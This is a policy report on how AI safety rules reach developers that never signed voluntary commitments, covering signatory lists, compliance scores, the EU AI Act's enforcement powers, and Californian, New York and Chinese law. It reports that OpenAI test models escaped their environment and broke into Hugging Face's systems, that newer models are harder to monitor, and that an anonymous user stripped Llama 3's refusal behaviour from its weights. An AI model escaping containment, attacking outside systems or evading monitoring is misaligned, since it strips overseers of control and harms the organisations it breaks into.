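# Applying safety requirements to AI developers outside voluntary commitments

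## Who is outside the voluntary commitments

Since 2023, several governments have persuaded AI developers to promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish some of what they find. A voluntary framework is a set of such promises that developers choose to sign and that is not itself law. The best-known American laboratories have all signed at least one. Many other developers have signed nothing, or only part of a framework. They include companies that refused, companies too small for anyone to have approached, companies abroad, and individuals who alter a published model and post the result. A developer is a non-signatory of any framework it has not signed, regardless of its actual safety practices.

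Inspectors can take a toy maker's dangerous toys off the shelves even if the company has never heard of its trade association's code, because product safety law applies to anyone who sells toys. The European Union's AI Act takes the same approach. It puts most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market, which means making a product or model available in a territory for the first time, triggers most of those duties. A company that trains a model and never offers it to anyone in the EU has not placed it on the market there.

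Whether a model is general-purpose or open-weight affects which developers safety requirements can reach, and how. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers set during training, that anyone can download, run and alter.

### The frameworks and their signatories

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set them out, the sixteen companies promised to:

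- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, and let outsiders do so (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- guard unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- research harms to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

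The promises cover only new models more powerful than a stated benchmark, which was the industry's frontier at the time for the July group and each company's own most advanced model for the September group.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu, the Chinese firm now called Z.ai. Four more have joined since. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework. In it, a company typically names the abilities that would worry it, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the protections it will add when a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition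 of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the main promise a year and a half after the summit. Eight of the twelve frameworks included the strongest undertaking, which is to set conditions for halting a model's development.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must meet the duties in the EU's AI Act, and signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show that it does. The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all such providers, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to the few with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories. Eight are American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER. The other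 thirteen are Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list does not include Meta or any major Chinese developer.

The list of signatories changes. Kroet (2025) reported 26 names on 1 August 2025, and an older copy of the European Commission page has 28. Eight little-known firms have since dropped off the list and one has been added, without explanation. Anyone relying on a signature should check the list that day.

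In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised red-teaming, dedicated safety teams, data security and some openness about their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in January 2025 that these commitments closely resembled those of Western companies. So although DeepSeek has not signed the Brussels or Seoul commitments, it is wrong to say it has made none.

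The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes the four parts of the one-page accord: an outside auditor, an independent board committee, internal monitoring of models during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

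### Five types of developer on the outside

One type is **a large firm that refuses to sign**. Meta is the clear example, though it has refused only the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. But Meta signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the 2026 accord and a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026). In June 2026 it had not joined the American government's voluntary review of new models, which OpenAI and Google had joined. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was pressing Meta to take part. This type is the easiest for officials to deal with, since they know who the firm is and where its offices are.

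**Some small firms may never have been asked to sign.** No good documented example exists, because such a firm has refused nothing and left no record. The White House collected its signatures from companies it already knew. Any provider can sign the EU Code by filling in a form, and several obscure firms have done so, but a small developer has to know about the Code first. Researchers also miss these firms. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and the main comparative index of company safety covers companies drawn largely from a leaderboard of the most capable models.

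Some developers outside the commitments are foreign firms that sell a service. Alibaba Cloud, for example, sells access to its Qwen models over the internet. It has not signed the Seoul commitments and has taken no public position on the EU Code. Customers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, so there are no goods for customs officers to stop at a border. But the company keeps control of the model and can change it, withdraw it, or stop serving a country. Which firms count as foreign depends on where the official is. To an official in Brussels, OpenAI and Anthropic are also foreign sellers, and they have signed.

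**A foreign firm publishing open weights.** DeepSeek, also Chinese, lets anyone download its main models. It cannot control the downloaded copies, so a later promise to fix or withdraw a model would not affect them. A company can belong to two types at once. DeepSeek also runs a paid service, and Alibaba publishes weights for many Qwen models, so it is more useful to classify each model by how it reaches its users.

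**Some people alter and repost models anonymously.** In May 2024, someone using the name failspy posted altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that stores AI models and lets others download them). These versions mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, because failspy had found the internal signal that accompanies a refusal and removed it from the weights. Meta had made safety commitments about its models, but the person who undid part of its safety work had made none, and an authority that has only a screen name does not know whom to contact.

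### How much a signature proves

Neither of the two relevant bodies of evidence supports a simple division between careful signatories and careless non-signatories.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. One, paraphrased, is whether the company has an insider threat detection programme. They then searched each of the sixteen signatories' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

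The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies of July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. The average for guarding model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, which does not match the company scores beside it. There was evidence of sharing non-public information with the government only for OpenAI and Anthropic. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

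A zero in this study means that the search found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but publish little about it, and there can be good security reasons for that. Some firms also signed promises that hardly applied to them, such as protecting the weights of models they did not develop. Even so, the study gives little support for treating a signature as evidence that a company keeps its promises. More than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Because the study has no comparison group of non-signatories, the scores cannot show whether signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

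The best source for a comparison of that sort is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Its summer edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, and no company got above a C+.

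| Developer | White House 2023: study score | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | Index score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed, framework published | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed, framework published | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | Signed, framework published | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Signed, framework published | Declined | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | Signed, no framework | No public stance | 0.88 |
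| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | Not signed | No public stance | 0.87 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Signed, framework published | One chapter only | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Not signed | No public stance | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Signed, no framework | Signed | 0.33 |

The four full signatories of the EU Code average 1.82 and the other five average 0.84, so there is some association. I would not rely on it, because part of it is built into the scores, which count signing the Code and signing the Seoul commitments as two of the 37 indicators. There are also exceptions in both directions. Mistral signed both texts and came last, without the safety framework that Seoul signatories promised to publish, while Meta declined the Code and came fourth.

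The Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain gives the cleanest comparison because it grades companies on safety benchmarks, safeguards and recorded incidents, not on promises. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had signed neither text. Alibaba Cloud got a C-, ahead of Meta (D-) and of Mistral and xAI (both F), and DeepSeek got a D-. Low overall grades for non-signatories may partly reflect missing information, because Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, like Mistral and xAI, did not return the institute's questionnaire. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice.

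According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer said that none of the developers requires itself to apply its commitments strictly when rivals don't. If that is right, each capable developer outside the commitments loosens them for the companies that made them.

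### What a requirement needs to take effect

A safety requirement, voluntary or not, changes what a developer does against its own inclination only if four things are in place:

1. **A rule that applies.** Some law, or at least a contract, covers this developer, this model and this territory.
2. **An identifiable addressee.** An authority can name the person or company responsible and deliver an order to them.
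3. **A way to check.** Someone other than the developer can find out, by testing, inspection or access to documents, whether the model meets the rule.
4. **Something the addressee can lose.** Money, sales, access to a market or a valuable contract is at stake, and it outweighs the cost of complying.

All four are necessary. A heavy fine is useless against a person nobody can find, and a perfect test of a model is useless if no rule forbids what the test shows.

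Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a related standard from political theory, Mark Bovens's account of accountability. Under this standard, outsiders must be able to see what an agent does, and a competent body must be able to make the agent justify itself and to impose consequences. These conditions correspond roughly to the last two items above. The first two items have no counterpart because Bovens assumes that the agent and the body already stand in a known relation, which is often in doubt with AI developers. Rost's example of a regime that meets the standard is the American Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices. The agency reviews devices before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

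The 2023 White House commitments do badly on this test. It is clear which companies they cover, but no law makes those companies comply, nobody set up any monitoring, and a company that breaks its word risks only embarrassment. The 2026 accord adds outside auditors, but they report to the company's own board. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord's lack of legal force with EU fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The EU Code carries weight because of those fines, which do not depend on whether a company has signed it.

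The five types of developer tend to fail the test at different points. Meta is easy to identify, has European offices and has a great deal of turnover to lose. A small firm is just as easy to identify once somebody notices it, but the rule may exempt it because of its size. A foreign seller with no staff or property in the territory may have nothing there to lose except its customers. Open weights are unusually easy to check because an authority can download and test them, but punishing the publisher does not recall copies that others have already downloaded. If a developer is known only by a screen name on a model hub, an authority has nobody to send an order to, and the hub is the nearest party with a legal name and an address.

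## Checking which binding rules already apply

A developer that has signed no voluntary commitments may still have legal duties, and an official should find out which ones before drafting new rules. These duties depend on what the developer made, where it offers it, and when it first offered it. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. California and New York have laws that set duties for a few very large developers. China regulates anyone who offers generative AI to its public, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

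### When a model comes under the AI Act

Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a provider makes a model available on the EU market when it supplies the model there as part of its business for others to use or pass on, even if it charges nothing. Free chatbots and free model weights therefore count. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include examples such as selling access over the internet, uploading a model to a public hub, and building it into an app. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

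According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that day on, but providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so an official who writes to Meta about it today can't yet accuse the company of breaching these duties.

Unreleased models are the hardest case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion became important in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from the Act's definitions of model, provider and placing on the market that its safety duties depend on a release. On that reading, a developer could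 run a dangerous model in-house for months without those duties applying.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against relying on this exclusion. She points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model kept for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The Act's preamble gives her position some support. It exempts a provider's purely internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. Breaking into a company with European users might well fail the second condition. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the operative definition still contains the exclusion. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic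 over such incidents and that the Act's coverage of escaped test models was in question. Until the Commission or a court settles this, an adviser should treat released models as clearly covered and unreleased ones as doubtful.

### What the provider owes

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. It requires the provider to:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and hand it to the authorities on request;
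- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

These are mostly documentation duties, and a provider could meet all of them without testing whether its model helps people build weapons. The Act also exempts some open-weight models from the first two. It requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, a person in the EU who answers to EU authorities.

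The safety duties themselves are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could do significant harm across the EU, for example to public health or security, and spread widely through products built on them. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's list of such risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Whether a model qualifies depends initially on a compute threshold. Providers of qualifying models must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models and the computers they run on.

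They must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. This duty arises before release, which counts against the argument that the Act ignores everything before release. An official can also quickly check whether a large non-signatory has notified the Commission.

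### Showing compliance without the Code

A provider that declines to sign the Code of Practice has the same duties as a signatory but must prove compliance another way. The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. According to its *General FAQ*, non-signatories must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares their measures with the Code's. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

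The gap analysis uses the Code as the standard even for companies that rejected it. If Meta, for instance, offers an alternative to one of the Code's security measures, it has to argue that the alternative is as good, and it might succeed. But the FAQ gives the gap analysis only as an example, so a provider could choose another method.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act either. When the Commission published the Code, it said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

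### The AI Office's powers, in the order of use

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to begin with informal talks about a provider's risk assessments and safeguards, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If those talks fall short, it can use its formal powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. This power takes the least effort to use and most directly addresses companies that publish nothing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

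**Evaluation and access (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can examine the model itself. This is the only power that lets it check a provider's statements against the model's behaviour. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In 2026, the Commission adopted a regulation on the procedure for evaluations and fines.

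The European Commission's online copy of *Article 93* sets out three kinds of corrective measure. The Commission can request that a provider comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which contains the duty to appoint a representative. It can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Providers may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, as it does in competition cases.

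The first of these measures does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. So if the Commission thinks that a non-signatory has done too little about biological risk, it has to evaluate the model before it can request mitigation. The text lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, provided this is "necessary and appropriate", but it is hard to imagine the Commission defending a ban in court without one.

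Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) lists four grounds, each of which requires intent or negligence: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The same ceiling applies to all four, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for unanswered requests and refused access. He estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover is more than 9 billion euros. For a firm with a turnover of two million euros, the ceiling would be 15 million euros, but the Commission would have to set a proportionate fine far below it.

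A breach of Article 55 is a ground for a fine, so the Commission can in principle punish poor safety work without first requesting a correction. In practice it would need evidence, and the provider holds most of it.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Some later reports give 29 August, the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed the requests.

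The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that she wanted to know how they prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not replied to informal copyright questions.

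The Commission's information requests almost certainly reached some companies that never signed the Code, since more than 30 companies received one and the longest known list of signatories has 28 names. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. This also suggests that some are non-signatories, because no major Chinese developer has signed. The Commission has not published the names. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, all of them signatories, and the five large developers that Euractiv contacted, including Meta, did not immediately reply.

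That inference holds only for the copyright requests. It is unknown whether the Commission has formally asked any non-signatory about safety. Virkkunen said that the safety requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so a company that keeps its distance may be more likely to receive a request. Meta would be an obvious candidate, since Borak names it, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as a company whose models had been involved in hacking incidents.

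The follow-up that has become public concerns signatories. In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Commission officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had briefed Brussels before the incidents became public. This contradicts Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, who had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

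Forkast counted no fines in the first 32 days. In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. In their open letter, the groups also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify details such as computing use and test results.

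Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employs more than 140 people, of whom over 40 work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 in July. Either figure is little more than one person for each company that received a request. The office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff in September, including technologists and lawyers. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of this size can send and read letters and could probably evaluate one or two models with outside help, but it could not evaluate every non-signatory's models as they come out.

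### National authorities and the postponed rules

The Commission alone enforces the Act for general-purpose models, so slow national governments hold back enforcement only for other AI products. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline was 2 August 2025.

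The AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, also postponed the rules that those authorities will mostly enforce, which are the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A small firm that sells a recruitment tool and has never heard of any voluntary framework will therefore have no high-risk duties under the Act for another year, though it must still comply with existing data protection and discrimination law.

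The EU AI Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices already apply. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), since 2 August 2026 chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and providers must put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio and video. The banned practices include systems that exploit vulnerable people. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Act has also banned, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. These rules have no exemption for small or little-known developers, and they may be the only part of the Act that currently applies to a firm that was never asked to make voluntary commitments.

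A national official with concerns about a general-purpose model can ask the Commission to use its powers. Anyone else can use the AI Office's complaint tool. Businesses that build on a model have a separate channel for reporting its provider's failure to meet its duties, and people who work with a provider can report breaches in confidence.

### California, New York and Washington

Two American states have turned part of the voluntary frameworks into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its full duties apply to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services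 within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework also commits a violation. This makes the main promise of the Seoul commitments a legal duty for companies above the limits, including any that never made the promise. But each company writes its own framework. SB 53 requires it to say what it will do about catastrophic risk and to do it, and sets no maximum level of risk, so a reluctant developer can comply by publishing a modest framework and following it.

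SB 53 covers unreleased models somewhat better than the AI Act does. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Huxiu notes that SB 53 also counts the computing used in later retraining towards its compute threshold, and that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act lists development itself as a trigger. But Huxiu adds that the core disclosure duties in the state laws still arise at deployment, and that these laws control training indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

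New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so until then an adviser can warn a developer about it but can't invoke it.

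The main threat to both statutes is federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress. The order could not itself repeal any state law. A state AI law stops binding developers only if Congress displaces it or a court blocks it, so those are the two things to check before relying on SB 53. According to Uuk's November newsletter, Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, partly over concerns about AI and data centres. The new Congress, which sits from January 2027, is less likely than the present one to remove state duties without replacing them with federal ones, though any bill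 would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### China's binding rules

DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, but both are subject to binding rules in China. The main one is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, which covers anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion, which in practice means most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can inspect a provider, require it to explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to stop offering a service.

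The technical standard that accompanied the registration system from February 2024 requires a provider, before launch, to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, further rules have required providers to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata.

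China's registration requirement is stricter in form than the European regime, because a provider must satisfy the regulator before it opens to the public, but its aims are different. The risks in the standard are largely about content: threats to the political order, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, and infringement of people's rights. The standard does not include the tests for weapons assistance or loss of control that Article 55 requires. The Interim Measures also exclude services not offered to the mainland public, so they do little to regulate weights that a European company downloads. A Brussels official can infer from a model's registration in China that the company can prepare for an inspection and answer a regulator, but can infer very little about whether the model poses the dangers the AI Act covers.

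If a service from abroad does not comply with China's rules, the regulator can have it blocked by technical means, without needing to fine anyone or find a local office to contact.

| Law | Who has duties | Main safety duties | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties only for models with systemic risk | Test, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
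| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; full duties only above a revenue limit | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California, with a 72-hour reporting period | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Anyone offering generative AI to the mainland public | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content controls | Suspension or blocking of the service; fines under other laws | Applies since 15 August 2023 |

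### Whether a code backed by law reaches the companies that refuse it

Defenders of the European design say that a company gains little by refusing the Code, because it keeps the same duties and has to answer more questions. Christoph thinks that if the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently, Meta will have to choose between joining the Code and accepting heavier scrutiny. The Commission also fines large technology companies under its other digital laws, and Fortune reported billions of euros in these fines in one week of July 2026.

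The objection is that four months of enforcement have produced only letters. The known contact with non-signatories concerns copyright and training data, which doesn't show whether their models are safe. Nobody has reported an evaluation under Article 92, and a company that wants to say as little as possible can probably satisfy a request for information with carefully chosen documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has said enforcement is not at the level he would like. It also summarises a New York Times report that concerns about competitiveness, along with limits on staff and budget, have slowed the Act down.

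Four months is a short time, and the Commission has moved slowly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms came under that law in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and issued its first fine, 120 million euros against X, in December 2025. At that pace, the first fine for a substantive breach of the AI Act would come around the end of 2028, when the model in question would be long out of date. A fine for ignoring a request could come much sooner, because the Commission would only have to show that the company received the request and did not answer.

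So the claim is true in law, and probably also in practice when it comes to obtaining information. A non-signatory that sells in Europe must answer the Commission's questions or risk a fine. There is no public evidence yet that the Act has made any company that refused to sign test a model more thoroughly, delay a release or add a safeguard. The first real evidence would be the Commission evaluating a non-signatory's model and then requesting changes. Until then, an official dealing with Meta or Alibaba can use the Act as a basis for asking questions, but can't assume that anyone in Brussels has checked the answers.

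## Setting duties that small developers can meet

Lawmakers deliberately exempted most small developers from these safety duties. A ten-person firm can't pay for months of biological testing, which costs it as much as it costs Google. When California's legislature was drafting SB 53, a committee added a revenue limit "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The difficulty with exempting small firms is that they can also make dangerous models.

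### Three ways to measure smallness

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that generates language or images normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, which triggers the safety duties, though the provider can contest this. California's threshold is 10^26, and developers cannot contest it.

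These numbers are easier to grasp as money. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Prices vary a lot with the chip and the contract, but a firm that reaches the California limit is unlikely to be short of money.

**Revenue** is California's other test. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", according to the National Law Review. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Developers that exceed only the compute limit must publish a high-level transparency report but no safety framework, according to another California State Assembly analysis. They must still report critical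 safety incidents to the state. The committee first set the revenue limit at $100 million. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, and also dropped models below the compute limit from the bill (California State Assembly, 2025).

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor indicator of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing counts as small, and a fast-growing one still counts as small until the following January.

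Company size matters less. EU law generally counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most 50 million euros or a balance sheet of at most 43 million. Such a firm must still meet the AI Act's duties if it provides general-purpose AI models. The Act's preamble only calls for simpler ways to comply, at a cost that isn't excessive.

### A capable model under every limit

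A hypothetical company in Toronto has twelve staff and $3 million in revenue. It trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations, which costs about $7 million at the prices above, and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Thanks to good training methods, the model can give a novice real help in writing self-spreading malware.

| Duty | Developer above every limit | The Toronto firm |
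|---|---|---|
| EU: documentation, information for integrators, copyright policy, training-data summary | Yes | Yes |
| EU: appoint a representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | Yes |
| EU: test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California: publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| California: transparency report for each new frontier model | Yes | No |
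| California: report critical safety incidents | Yes | No |
| New York, from January 2027: safety framework and 72-hour incident reports | Yes | No |

Every duty that concerns the malware no longer applies. The firm would still have European paperwork to complete, though some of it would no longer be required if the firm released the model's weights under a free and open licence. If a customer used the model to shut down a hospital, these laws would not require the firm to tell any AI regulator. Illinois's law also targets the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

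### How well the compute limit works

Lawyers and policy analysts have disagreed about whether a fixed compute limit will become too broad or too narrow. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned that as computing improves, more models would cross the limit and the law would reach more developers. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that as training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same ability, so the limit misses models as powerful as those it was written for.

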